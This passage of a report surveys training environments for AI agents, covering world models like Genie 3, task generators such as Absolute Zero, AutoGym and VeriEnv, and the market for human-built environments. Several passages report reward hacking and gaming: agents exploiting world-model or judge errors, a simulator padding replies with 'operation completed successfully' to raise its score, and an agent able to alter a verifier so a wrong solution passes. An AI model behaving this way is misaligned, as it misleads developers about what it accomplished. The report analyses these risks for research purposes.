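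More randomness made the model harder to exploit, because a trick that depends on one particular wrong prediction stops working when the prediction varies. Too much randomness made the model impossible to learn from. The best setting was in between, and finding it required testing agents in the real game. A researcher who chose the temperature by the score in the learned model would have picked 0.10, which had the lowest score in the real game.

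Ha and Schmidhuber's model was tiny by current standards and learned from 10,000 random attempts at one level, while Genie 3 learned from far more varied video. Their controller could also read the model's internal memory, which gave it more direct access to the model's weaknesses than any view of the screen, whereas SIMA 2 receives only images. Genie 3's errors are therefore probably rarer and harder to find, but a longer search gives an agent more chances to find them, as it does with a flawed judge of interestingness.

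An agent in a Genie world can also exploit two learned models. It could find movements that make the world model produce a convenient picture, or behaviour that the reward model wrongly accepts. The two errors can combine. If an object turns into a red mushroom as the agent approaches, a judge that sees only the video could reasonably pass the agent.

The usual remedy is to keep collecting experience from the real environment. DreamerV3, the algorithm that OMNI-EPIC uses, trains its policy on a world model's predictions but also gathers new experience from the actual simulator. If the policy exploits a false prediction, the model can then be trained on what really happens. This isn't possible for a sweet shop that exists only in Genie 3. It has no original in which to test the agent, so the gap that Ha and Schmidhuber measured can't be measured directly.

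### From generated worlds to robots and cars

*World-Gymnast* (2026) trains a policy for a robot arm inside a video model, then tests it on a real robot, where the policy can't benefit from the video model's errors about how objects move. The video model was trained on recordings of real robots and their actions. A vision-language model evaluates each generated attempt and provides the reward, much as Gemini does for SIMA 2. The paper reports better results on the real robot than from imitating human demonstrations alone or from reinforcement learning in a conventional software simulator.

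The Genie 3 experiment lacks this kind of evidence, because neither the world model nor its judge can make a real object move. The setting here is also narrower. The video model imitates one kind of robot doing tabletop tasks, for which recordings exist, whereas Genie is appealing because it can generate places for which nobody has any data. Success on the tabletop tasks doesn't establish that training in those places would work.

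Julian Togelius, a professor at NYU Tandon, found SIMA 2 interesting and was open-minded about its use for robots, according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He noted that reality is harder than video games in some ways and easier in others. For instance, a keyboard and mouse have little in common with the motors of a robot hand, and the SIMA Team lists precise low-level control among its unsolved problems.

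Self-driving cars are a more immediate application. In February 2026, Google DeepMind announced that Waymo, its sister company, had built a driving simulator on Genie 3. Sci-Tech Today's *Waymo Taps DeepMind's Genie 3 to Build 'Waymo World Model'* describes how it works. Genie 3 gets its general knowledge from a large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo then adapts the model to driving. The simulator generates both camera images and laser sensor readings for a car. Engineers can control it with text, steering and speed commands, or changes to a scene's layout, and they can turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation.

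Waymo wants the simulator for events that its cars almost never meet, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road or a plane landing on a freeway. The company already had nearly 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving and billions of simulated miles, so it had enough data on routine traffic. These examples describe what the simulator can produce, but they don't establish that practising in it makes a car drive more safely.

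That would be difficult to establish for the cases that matter most. Waymo can check a simulated lane change against a huge number of real ones, but it has few or no recordings of cars meeting elephants, so it can't easily tell whether a simulated elephant moves or shows up on the laser sensors as a real one would. Testing a car in a strange scene can still reveal a fault, even if the scene is not quite right, because engineers can judge whether the failure is plausible. Training on the same scene is riskier, since the car may learn to rely on the simulator's errors.

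## How do language models generate training tasks for language-model agents?

A language-model agent that repairs software or compares suppliers works with files, databases and web pages, so its training environment doesn't need generated video like Genie's. The environment still needs tasks and a verifier, which language models can supply in several ways. A model can set problems for itself, write a complete program for an agent to use, or simulate the program by generating its responses.

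These designs also differ in how they determine the reward. A verifier can run a program, check stored data, or use a model's judgment. A program gives the same verdict every time, but its accuracy depends on the code. A model can score work that no program can, but an agent may learn to get high scores from the model instead of doing the task.

### Problems that a model sets itself

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave one language model two jobs: proposing programming problems and solving them. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program removes duplicates from a list and adds up what is left. For the input [2, 2, 5], the output is 7. The system withholds one of the three parts and asks the solver for it:

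- *Deduction.* The solver gets the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- *Abduction.* The solver gets the program and the output, and looks for an input that fits. Here [7] is as good an answer as [2, 2, 5].
- *Induction.* The solver gets half of a set of inputs and outputs, plus a short description, and writes the program. The other half tests it.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input. Python runs them and records the output, so the model doesn't have to supply the answer. The system discards programs that crash, return nothing or use packages that could harm the computer. It also runs each program twice and discards it if the outputs differ, since no solver could reliably predict a random result. Python then scores the solver's answers, for instance by running the program on the solver's proposed input. Only the description in induction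 problems goes unchecked, so it may not match the program.

The solver attempts each problem several times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

*r* = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and *r* = 1 − *s* otherwise.

A proposal that fails the Python checks costs the proposer a point. Zhao and colleagues intend the formula to favour problems of moderate difficulty, but how hard the best-paid problems are depends on the number of attempts. On a problem with a true pass rate of *p*, a proposer whose solver makes *n* attempts earns on average

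(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where the second term removes the cases in which every attempt fails. With 8 attempts, this is highest at a pass rate of about 26%. With 64 attempts, it is highest at about 6%. The learnability score *p*(1 − *p*) always peaks at 50%, so Absolute Zero's proposer has a reason to write harder problems than that score would select. In this respect the formula is closer to the preferences of Barber and Denain's interviewees.

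Training starts with a single example, a program that returns its input. The system stores every valid problem, including those that earned the proposer no reward. Prompts for new deduction and abduction problems contain a few stored problems, chosen at random, and an instruction to write something different.

The model saw no human-written problems during this training, although it had already learned from human text and code. Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems, which scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 mathematics problems. However, that model started from a general-purpose Qwen model, and Absolute Zero reached only about 46.8 from the same starting point. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was just 3.2 points,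 so part of the improvement may depend on abilities that the Qwen models already had.

Absolute Zero's solver gives one answer per problem instead of acting over many steps. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that can read and write files and sets its own tasks, but isn't trained on them. It sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, then set itself the same one in the next run. Its tasks also resembled those common in its training data. They were most varied when it stored each one with the actions it took and their results. Absolute Zero uses ordinary code to store tasks, so its archive doesn't depend on the model to update it.

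### Planning the answer before the question

A model that writes a question first may produce one that its environment can't answer. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, reverse the order. Their system plans a solution, then builds an environment that contains it. One of their examples, about purchasing at a manufacturer of metal parts, goes through these steps:

1. **Setting.** The system receives a subject area and a list of tools, which here can list datasets, show their columns and run code. A language model invents the company and a manager who buys metals for it.
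2. **Blueprint.** The model plans a solution: select this quarter's deliveries from Asia-Pacific metals suppliers, calculate the share that arrived on time, find the company's standard for on-time delivery, and compare the two. It then words the manager's question vaguely. He has heard that these suppliers are doing fine and wants to know whether they are "actually hitting the mark this quarter".
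3. **Environment.** The system creates a table of 800 deliveries and another of 200 company policies.
4. **Answer.** It carries out the planned calculation on the finished tables. Of 96 deliveries, 78 were on time, which is 81.25% and below the standard of 90%.
5. **Verifier.** It turns this result and the blueprint into a list of checks.

The blueprint also includes traps. One policy sets an 85% standard for a different measure, eight deliveries belong to suppliers that have moved to another region, and the delivery log shows only 50 rows at a time.

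An agent can fall into these traps and still reach the right conclusion. If it applied the 85% standard, for example, it would correctly report that the suppliers fall short, since 81.25% is below both standards. The verifier therefore also checks which standard the agent used and whether its on-time rate is within one percentage point of the correct rate. Mistakenly including the eight reclassified deliveries would change the rate by less than a point if six or seven of them were on time, so the verifier checks for those records separately.

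Before accepting a task, the system checks that no other answer is equally defensible. The purchasing example suggests this is hard to guarantee. Twelve deliveries carry a retired category label, "Precision Metals", and the verifier requires the agent to exclude them. If the label is an old name for the same category, an analyst could reasonably include them.

When the system finds a missing resource or an inconsistent answer, it repairs the faulty part and rebuilds. It doesn't repair a valid task just because an agent fails it, since such repairs would gradually make the tasks easier. In one set of 350 drafts, 57% were initially hard for Claude Opus 4.6 (an average score below 0.30). After three rounds of repair and the removal of 70 tasks, 39% of the remaining 280 were hard. Much of the original difficulty therefore came from faults. People also inspected every remaining task.

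Noronha and colleagues compared this set with one made with easier settings, one written by human experts, and one produced by Agent World Model, an earlier generator. All four sets used the same seven office tools, such as document readers and a contact list. The shares below are for Claude Opus 4.6, which attempted each task eight times. A task counted as easy if the average score was at least 0.80.

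| Collection | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, 300 tasks | 21.5% | 12.4% | 66.1% |
| Agent World Model, 217 tasks | 4% | 6% | 90% |
| AutoGym, easier settings, 297 tasks | 10% | 34.7% | 55.3% |
| AutoGym, harder settings, 280 tasks | 39% | 10% | 51% |

The settings clearly change the difficulty, but the harder set isn't necessarily better for training. Its share of medium-difficulty tasks is less than a third of the easier set's, and those tasks are the most useful when a developer can run only small groups of attempts.

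AutoGym can also adapt its settings to an agent. It groups the agent's results by the abilities that tasks require, then lowers the demand on an ability if the agent's success rate is below 30% and raises it if the rate is above 80%. After the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b repeatedly failed tasks involving dates and schedules, AutoGym generated 92 more tasks of that kind. About 41% were hard or medium for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 11% for Claude Opus 4.6. The new tasks exposed a weakness specific to gpt-oss-120b, but this comparison doesn't show that training on them would fix it. The only training experiment used one model with 8 billion parameters, which improved over 500 steps.

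Generating each task costs about $2 to $4. The reward depends on stored data and a calculation when the answer is something like a number or a changed record, but it depends partly on a model's judgment when the answer is open-ended.

### Practising on copies of websites

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) introduces VeriEnv, which copies existing websites rather than inventing companies as AutoGym does. It trains agents on copies because mistakes on a live site can affect other users, many sites block automated visitors, and only the company that runs a site can reset it or inspect its database.

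VeriEnv gives screenshots of a website to a coding agent based on GPT-5.2. The agent writes a working copy with its own database, then tests the copy in an automated browser and fixes the bugs it finds. It also writes a Python interface that lets other programs query the site directly. Copying a site and generating its tasks takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average. The researchers made 149 copies and 7,400 tasks, so a task costs about seven cents.

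A language model writes each task together with a validation program. On the copy of an apartment-listing site, one task is to sort the apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and minimum monthly price of the first one. The validation program runs the same search through the Python interface. If the search fails, the task is invalid. Otherwise, the result becomes the expected answer, and the verifier checks that the agent's reply includes it.

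This reward is based on stored data, so it doesn't depend on how convincingly an agent describes its work. But the verifier can share errors with the site. For example, if the web page and the Python interface use the same faulty sorting code, the verifier will expect the wrong apartment. A check that only looks for the right name and price could also pass an agent that copies the whole list. Verdicts can be consistent and still wrong, and human evaluators found the automated judge correct in 76% of the cases they examined.

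Chae and colleagues collected small models' attempts on 97 of the copied sites and trained the models to imitate the successful ones. This raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's success rate from 7.9% to 13.9% on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on websites outside the training set. Training on either of two alternative datasets lowered the rate. The improvement shows that the copies can be useful despite imperfect checks, though the trained model remained well below GPT-4o's 31.5%.

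### Language models that act as the environment

Writing software for an agent to practise with isn't always practical. The agent might need to learn a private company system that nobody can copy, or a service where mistakes can't be undone. A language model can simulate the software instead.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a model to predict what an agent would see after each action. The training data were more than 10 million recorded sequences of actions and replies from settings such as command lines, search engines, websites and phone apps. For each prediction, the model receives a description of the environment, the interaction so far and the agent's latest action. When another model graded predictions against real replies, the largest Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It scored only 37.8 on search results, because predicting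 them requires knowledge of web content that keeps changing.

The team used the model to simulate OpenClaw, an open-source assistant platform for work such as scheduling, sorting email and managing files. They extracted the user's request and the starting state, including files, accounts and installed applications, from each of a small number of real sessions. They then varied the requests and states to produce 4,000 simulated environments. Each environment has a rubric, a written description of what should be true at the end, which provides the reward.

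An agent with 35 billion parameters trained in these environments for up to 50 turns per task. Two benchmarks then tested it on assistant work:

| Training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None in simulated environments | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Simulated by Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Simulated by Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The agent gained 1.3 points on Claw-Eval and nothing on QwenClawBench with the general model as simulator. It gained 4.3 and 7.1 points on the same benchmarks, respectively, with Qwen-AgentWorld, so most of the improvement depended on the specialised simulator.

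The reward in this design is the hardest to verify of those described so far. If the simulator reports that an email was sent, there is no mail server to check, and the rubric can only be compared with the simulated events. An agent could therefore earn a reward for an action that would fail in the real application. The team had a related problem when it trained the simulator on scores from a model judge. The simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its replies, which raised its score without making the replies more accurate. One of the team's remedies was to base a tenth of the reward on checks by programs.

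### How much the starting state matters

The Qwen Team conclude that the starting state is the bottleneck. When it lacks detail, the simulator's replies are less faithful and the agent gains less from training. For example, if the starting state doesn't specify which files exist, the simulator has to invent them when the agent requests a list, then stay consistent with them for the rest of the task.

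Their experiment with agents that use software tools only partly supports this explanation. With ordinary simulation, the success rate fell from 32.4% to 31.5% on the Tool Decathlon benchmark and rose from 21.5% to 24.6% on the MCPMark benchmark. With added control instructions, the rates reached 36.1% and 33.8%. These instructions specify how the simulator should respond and what final state counts as success, but they also have it introduce errors and withhold results. The improvement could therefore come from harder practice as well as from more faithful replies.

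Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate text-based environments. In a household game and a science game, the simulator received a full description of the starting state and predicted the environment's next reply exactly in about 99% of cases. It had no such description for TextWorld, a family of text adventures, or WebShop, a simulated online shop, where its accuracy was about 71% and 79%, respectively.

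Exact matching understates how well the simulator did in TextWorld, however, because the same situation can be described in different words. Li and colleagues also let agents complete tasks inside the simulator, then replayed their actions in the real environment. In TextWorld, the replays succeeded 92% as often as agents that worked in the real environment from the start. The figure was 91% in the science game, where the simulator had the full starting state, and 67% in WebShop. The TextWorld figure is high partly because the tasks were very easy. Still, the results suggest that a missing starting state matters most in environments like a shop, where past replies and general knowledge aren't enough to predict which products a search should return.

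The Qwen Team avoided part of this problem by inventing the facts as well. To train agents that search the web, they created 1,000 fictional settings, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows. One contains a ranking of smartphones in 2029, with real brands but made-up phones. The system queries the database to get an answer before it writes the question, much as AutoGym does. The correct answer therefore comes from stored data, although a model still writes the search results and web pages that lead the agent to it.

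Because the facts are fictional, the agent also can't answer from memory and has to search, and it is less likely to mistake invented information for facts about the real world. On WideSearch, a test of collecting information from the real web, 60 training steps in these settings raised the 35-billion-parameter agent's score from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained with a live search engine for the same number of steps reached 45.6.

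The simulated search engine worked better here because it was less convenient than live search in a way that suited the test, so the result doesn't mean it was more realistic. The team had told it to leave important details out of its result summaries, which forced the agent to open pages. Page openings rose from 2.5 to 4 per task, while the agent trained on live search cut them to 1.5 because real summaries often contained enough information.

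### What takes the place of a judge of interestingness

None of these systems uses a model of interestingness to decide which tasks an agent should practise. Other filters and human choices do part of that job:

| System | Backing for the reward | How tasks are selected |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Running code | Solver's pass rate and a request for different problems |
| AutoGym | Stored data and calculation, with a model's opinion for open-ended answers | Chosen subject, difficulty settings and validity checks |
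| VeriEnv | Data on the copied site | Chosen websites and a check that each task works |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, assistant tasks | Rubric applied to simulated events | Variations on real sessions |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, search tasks | Database of fictional facts | Checks that facts are plausible but can't be found online |

AutoGym, VeriEnv and Qwen-AgentWorld rely mainly on their starting material to make tasks relevant to useful work. A task on a copied shopping site is probably relevant to online shopping, even if no model has judged its worth. However, the starting material also limits the range of tasks. VeriEnv can generate more tasks for its 149 websites, but somebody has to choose any additional sites.

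Absolute Zero has no such limit within programming, but it also has nothing to keep its problems worthwhile. The proposer is prompted to vary its problems, but its reward depends only on their validity and difficulty. As in the silverware problem, it could earn just as much reward from endless small variations on list processing as from problems that require new ideas.

Some recent systems ask a model to judge whether a new task is interesting. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, which generates tasks while evolving a population of language models. A large model receives an existing task and three others from the archive. It writes a harder version, an easier version or a new variant of the first task, depending on how many of the current models pass it. A judge model then compares the candidate with the three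 most similar tasks in the archive and decides whether it is interestingly new.

The system closely resembles OMNI-EPIC, but its tasks are questions with answers and a Python scoring function rather than worlds in which an agent acts. The model that wrote a task also tries to solve it and corrects errors in the scoring code. If no model in the population can solve the task, the system replaces it with its parent task. To improve the models without reinforcement learning, the system combines the weights of two parent models, adds small random changes, and keeps models that do well on tasks that stronger models fail.

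Dai and colleagues measured coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. Groups of eight models had 10.2% better coverage than a single much larger model, averaged over four model families, but the groups also had eight chances to answer. Their advantage was 2.0% over one ordinary model of the same size asked eight times. Both comparisons test the whole system, so neither shows how much the judge of novelty contributed.

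## Do frontier developers train on human-built or machine-generated environments?

Frontier developers use both, but the evidence for each concerns different companies. Interviews and news reports describe American laboratories, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, buying environments that people build. Technical reports, mostly from Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, describe environments that models generate. The two groups may still train in similar ways, because companies that sell environments can't see the ones a laboratory generates for itself, and a technical report may leave out what the developer bought.

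### What people build and what it costs

Barber and Denain's interviews, published in early 2026, are the most detailed account of the market. Some builders are startups that specialise in environments, while others, such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Laboratories also build environments in-house, which saves them the sellers' margin and keeps their training priorities secret. One founder reported seeing substantially more of this in-house work recently. *The flight simulator problem*, a newsletter from the vendor TinyFish, puts the number of companies building such environments at more than 35.

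Mathematics and coding environments came first and are still the most common. Interviewees expected rapid growth in environments for office work, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records. Many of these environments imitate a familiar product. On a copy of Airbnb, for example, the agent might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science* lists Slack, Salesforce and Gmail among the products that builders copy and can combine. If an environment includes both Slack and a code editor, the agent can get a message halfway through a coding task asking for a different feature.

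Barber and Denain collected these prices, mostly from their interviewees:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200–2,000 |
| One especially complex software task | Up to $20,000, rarely |
| Contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | About 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

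A copied application can support hundreds of tasks, so its cost per task may be small. A $20,000 website used for 200 tasks costs $100 per task. Coding environments more often contain a single task.

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, but the report isn't evidence that Anthropic spent the money. TinyFish puts Anthropic's reported spending at tens of millions of dollars a year. Even $1 billion would be small next to the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026.

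The main obstacle to building more environments is quality control. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Another said the difficulty of adding tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue. A researcher at a smaller laboratory worried about how to motivate contractors and make sure they weren't having language models do the work.

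A contractor's account of working for Mercor in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) suggests why supervision is difficult. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The contractor, who uses the name Katya, joined several hundred people writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria for a good answer. Such lists can serve as verifiers for work that has no equivalent of a software test, such as advertising copy. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it. Nobody told Katya who the customer was or what the project was for, and Mercor cancelled it within days of her joining. People in that position can follow instructions but can't easily judge whether a task suits its purpose.

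### Fictional companies

The Atlantic has reported on fictional companies that serve as training environments. According to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, which summarises that report, Turing created a fictional pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep. Its employees have salaries and personal lives, and the company has financial records, performance reviews, internal emails and office gossip. Former lawyers, bankers and consultants design other scenarios. One is a lawsuit over a death in an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 invented documents for the agent to read.

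The gossip has a practical purpose, because an agent in a real office has to find relevant information among irrelevant material. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells a mock holding company for agents to work in, told Forbes that accurate tests require the "noise" of real environments. Some builders buy such data from companies that have closed. Futurism's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* describes SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down and lets them sell their Slack archives, emails and code. SimpleClosure has handled nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered more than $1 million for founders, or roughly $10,000 per deal. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objects that the messages come from identifiable people, and a data seller warns that a model could output private details if the data is poorly anonymised.

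Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports that the startup Plato raised $16 million in October to build simulated jobs, with Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, among its backers. Language models can easily write the emails and records for a fictional company, so people don't necessarily build these environments by hand.

### What developers disclose about generated environments

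*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives an unusually clear breakdown of a model's agent training:

| Type of work | Tasks | Environment | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real search tools | Models |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Real software projects | Internet |
| Problem-solving with code | 5,908 | Real coding notebook | Internet |
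| General tool use | 4,417 | Generated | Models |

Only about 5% of these 85,267 tasks took place in generated environments, but models wrote the instructions for 64% of all the tasks. Whether DeepSeek trained mostly on human or machine material therefore depends on whether one counts the environments or the instructions.

Models also helped build the environments that the table lists as real. For software repair, DeepSeek collected GitHub issues and the code changes that fixed them. An agent then installed each project and ran its tests. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the human fix made at least one failing test pass and didn't break any passing test, so every remaining task had a known solution.

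The general tasks had no human solution, so DeepSeek's agent had to create one:

1. The agent collects data for a type of task, such as trip planning, and stores the data in a database.
2. It writes tools for querying the database.
3. It proposes a simple task, a program that solves it, and a second program that verifies the solution.
4. If the solution fails, the agent changes either program until the solution passes.
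5. It makes the task harder, updates both programs, and adds tools if necessary.

In one of the resulting tasks, a customer wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. The price of the second night's hotel determines how much the customer can spend on meals that day and how good the restaurants must be. Finding a combination that meets all the conditions is hard, but checking one is easy. The solution program can use only the tools and can't read the database directly, so an agent with the same tools should be able to solve the task too.

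DeepSeek then trained its model on the tasks and kept those with at least one success in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments. This filter removes tasks that no attempt passed, but not tasks whose verifier accepts wrong answers. Step 4 could produce such a verifier, since the agent can make a wrong solution pass by changing the program that checks it.

The remaining tasks were difficult. On a sample of 50, an earlier experimental version of the model succeeded on 12% of first attempts and GPT-5 on 62%. Training on the generated general tasks alone improved results on three benchmarks of tool use, whereas reinforcement learning on only search and coding did not. Because that comparison changes the subject of the tasks as well as their origin, it is better evidence that practising general tool use helps than that using model-generated tasks does.

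By September 2026, DeepSeek was training a model specifically to construct tasks. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model earns reward for tasks that are difficult and free of critical flaws. For a coding task, one agent picks a starting point in a project and designs the task, and another sets up the environment and removes traces of the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspector reviews their attempts for errors and possible exploits. If it finds any, a repair agent fixes them and the task goes through the checks again. DeepSeek also rechecks tasks each time it uses them in a new training run, because new attempts can expose faults that earlier ones did not.

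DeepSeek used standard training algorithms and claims that better tasks and environments "account for essentially all of the observed gains". Its new model scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, compared with 54.4% for its predecessor, V4-Flash. But the new model also has a different architecture, different pre-training data and nearly twice as many parameters, so this comparison can't confirm the claim.

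Other developers generate environments at a similar or larger scale. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu, describes more than 10,000 software environments in nine programming languages. This number isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's 1,827, because Zhipu's pipeline sets up existing projects around problems that people reported, while DeepSeek's general environments have newly written tools and tasks. Zhipu also generates command-line environments and has an environment for making slides, where a program checks the layout. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes the approach that relies least on people, a fully automatic pipeline that supplies data for every stage of training a research agent without human annotation.

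### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay more for each task. They estimate the cost of the computing that a task will use:

500,000 tokens per attempt × 64 attempts × $15 per million tokens = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 training runs = $2,400

The $15 is what xAI charged for output from Grok 4, and 64 is the number of attempts per task in DeepSeek-R1's training. An attempt used about 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and the 500,000 figure assumes that attempts would become five times longer within a year. With 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $480 over a task's lifetime, which matches their advice at the time to spend about $500 per task.

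In this argument, tasks and computing are complements, so too little of one wastes money spent on the other. A developer that will spend $2,400 on running a task shouldn't buy a bad one to save a few hundred dollars. Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task. They also expected laboratories to move away from procedurally generated tasks and low-paid contractors, and towards experts who spend months on the work.

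The three work at Mechanize, which sells environments of the kind they recommend, and their article ends with a recruitment notice. Their arithmetic is correct, but some inputs are debatable. For example, the Grok price includes any profit xAI makes, so a developer with spare computing capacity would pay less. More seriously, they explain why a good task is worth paying for without showing that a cheap task has to be bad.

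How good a cheap task has to be can be estimated from the same figures. AutoGym, the generator that plans an answer before writing the question, makes a task for about $3. Suppose a human-built task costs *P*, and running either kind of task costs *C*. With a fixed budget, a developer can use more generated tasks, so each one needs to be worth only

(3 + *C*) / (*P* + *C*)

as much as a human-built task for the two options to be equally good.

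| Price of a human-built task | Break-even value of a generated task when *C* = $480 | When *C* = $2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 71% | 92% |
| $1,000 | 33% | 71% |
| $2,000 | 19% | 55% |

Longer attempts strengthen the case for quality, as Erdil and colleagues say. If a human-built task costs $1,000, a generated task is the better purchase at the lower computing cost even if it's worth only 40% as much, but at the higher computing cost it has to be worth at least 71% as much. This calculation assumes that the value of tasks adds up. A model will probably learn less from the thousandth task of the same kind than from the first, which counts against any generator that keeps producing similar tasks.

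The $3 also excludes the cost of screening. Making 100 attempts at a task, as DeepSeek did, would cost $150 at Erdil and colleagues' prices if each attempt used 100,000 tokens, and $750 if each used 500,000. That is within the range of prices for human-built tasks, although some of the attempts can also count as training. A developer can stop testing a task early if it is clearly too easy, which saves most of the cost. The developer risks the full $2,400 only when a bad task gets through the checks.

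The predictions have had mixed results so far. In early 2026, most prices that Barber and Denain heard were still below a few thousand dollars. In September 2026, just after the year was up, DeepSeek reported investing heavily in automated generation. Laboratories may be paying more for some tasks while generating others, which would be consistent with the argument.

### Fresh tasks and more variety

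Besides costing less, a generation pipeline can make new tasks to suit the model as it improves, while purchased tasks stay the same. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, employees submitted cases from their own work where the model had failed, and the pipeline used these to build new environments with similar tools and conditions. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a way to reuse environments that have passed their checks, by giving them new tasks, adding faults or making them harder.

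Generation also makes it affordable to use many different environments. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes the number of environments as something developers can scale up, like model size. It cites daVinci-Env, a set of more than 45,000 software environments from over 10,000 projects. Scores on a software benchmark rose by about the same number of points with each doubling of the training data. At $1,000 each, 45,000 tasks would cost $45 million. *Agent World Model* (2026), whose pipeline writes a database, tools and verifiers for each invented scenario, reports that results improved as the number of environments rose from 10 to 100 to 526.

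Logarithmic growth also means that each additional environment contributes less. A developer with 20,000 environments would need another 20,000 to get the same improvement as going from 1,000 to 2,000. At that point, making better environments might be more efficient than adding more of the same kind.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) warns that generated environments are often idealised, so agents train under better conditions than they will meet in use. Ansari's fictional holding company addresses the same problem. But models can generate imperfections as well. AutoGym puts misleading records in its databases, and the Qwen Team had its simulator introduce errors and withhold results. Making an environment realistic requires knowing what goes wrong in real work, and people can supply that knowledge to a pipeline without writing every task.

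### Human and machine work in the same environment

Many products are hard to place in either category. A laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that builders have a model write the code and barely check it. A laboratory that buys a copied website from a human supplier may therefore be getting a machine-generated one. VeriEnv's coding agent copied websites for an average of $3.60 each, compared with a market price of $20,000. If a supplier also uses a coding agent, the buyer is probably paying mostly for testing and supervision, which interviewees described as the hardest part to do well.

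Builders also use models to test tasks that people wrote. Halluminate's *RL Environments for Financial Services* describes a benchmark of 88 problems about assessing a company before buying it. Finance professionals wrote and reviewed every problem, using anonymised data from real deals, but AI agents do part of the verification. Turing's *AGI Advance* (2026) describes a sales-work environment whose difficulty the company adjusts using pass@3, the chance that a model succeeds at least once in three attempts.

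In other pipelines, people provide the ideas and models generate environments and tasks from them. For *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering work, experts reviewed real work scenarios from the semiconductor industry. A pipeline then turned the scenarios into interactive environments and generated multi-step tasks. DeepSeek similarly starts from sessions in which employees and outside partners used its models. In both cases, people's work determines which subjects the environments cover, even if nobody writes the individual tasks.

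A buyer may therefore benefit more from knowing who checked a task than who wrote it. But if a person had to test every generated task by solving it, generation would lose much of its price advantage, because the developer would again be paying for expert time.

### Missing comparisons and undisclosed training data

A fair test would train two copies of one model with the same amount of computing, one on human-built tasks and the other on generated tasks about the same subject. A second version could instead keep total spending equal, including the cost of building and screening the tasks, since cheaper tasks leave more money for training.

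The closest available comparisons each lack part of this design. DeepSeek compared training on different subjects. The Qwen Team trained agents for the same number of steps with simulated and with live web search, but a live search engine isn't a collection of human-built tasks. Noronha and colleagues compared the difficulty of AutoGym's tasks and human experts' tasks, but didn't train a model on each set. High prices for human-built tasks show that buyers expect them to be useful, but they may want them mainly for subjects that their own generators handle badly.

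Closed laboratories could settle some of this from their own records, but they don't publish figures like those in DeepSeek's table. Outsiders don't know how many environments OpenAI or Anthropic uses, what share of them are machine-generated, how many the laboratories reject, or how much each kind improves a model.

Suppliers also know little about how developers use the environments they buy. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. But when they asked a founder whether customers used environments for reinforcement learning or to produce good examples for a model to imitate, the founder said the question was hard to answer. A laboratory could also buy one environment and have a model generate thousands of variations on it without the seller knowing.

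## Do skills learned in generated environments carry over to new tasks?

Some skills carry over. Language models trained on hundreds of machine-generated environments have improved on human-made benchmarks, although part of the gain may come from practice with answer formats and tool interfaces. There is much less evidence that judging interestingness with a model improves transfer.

### What a convincing test requires

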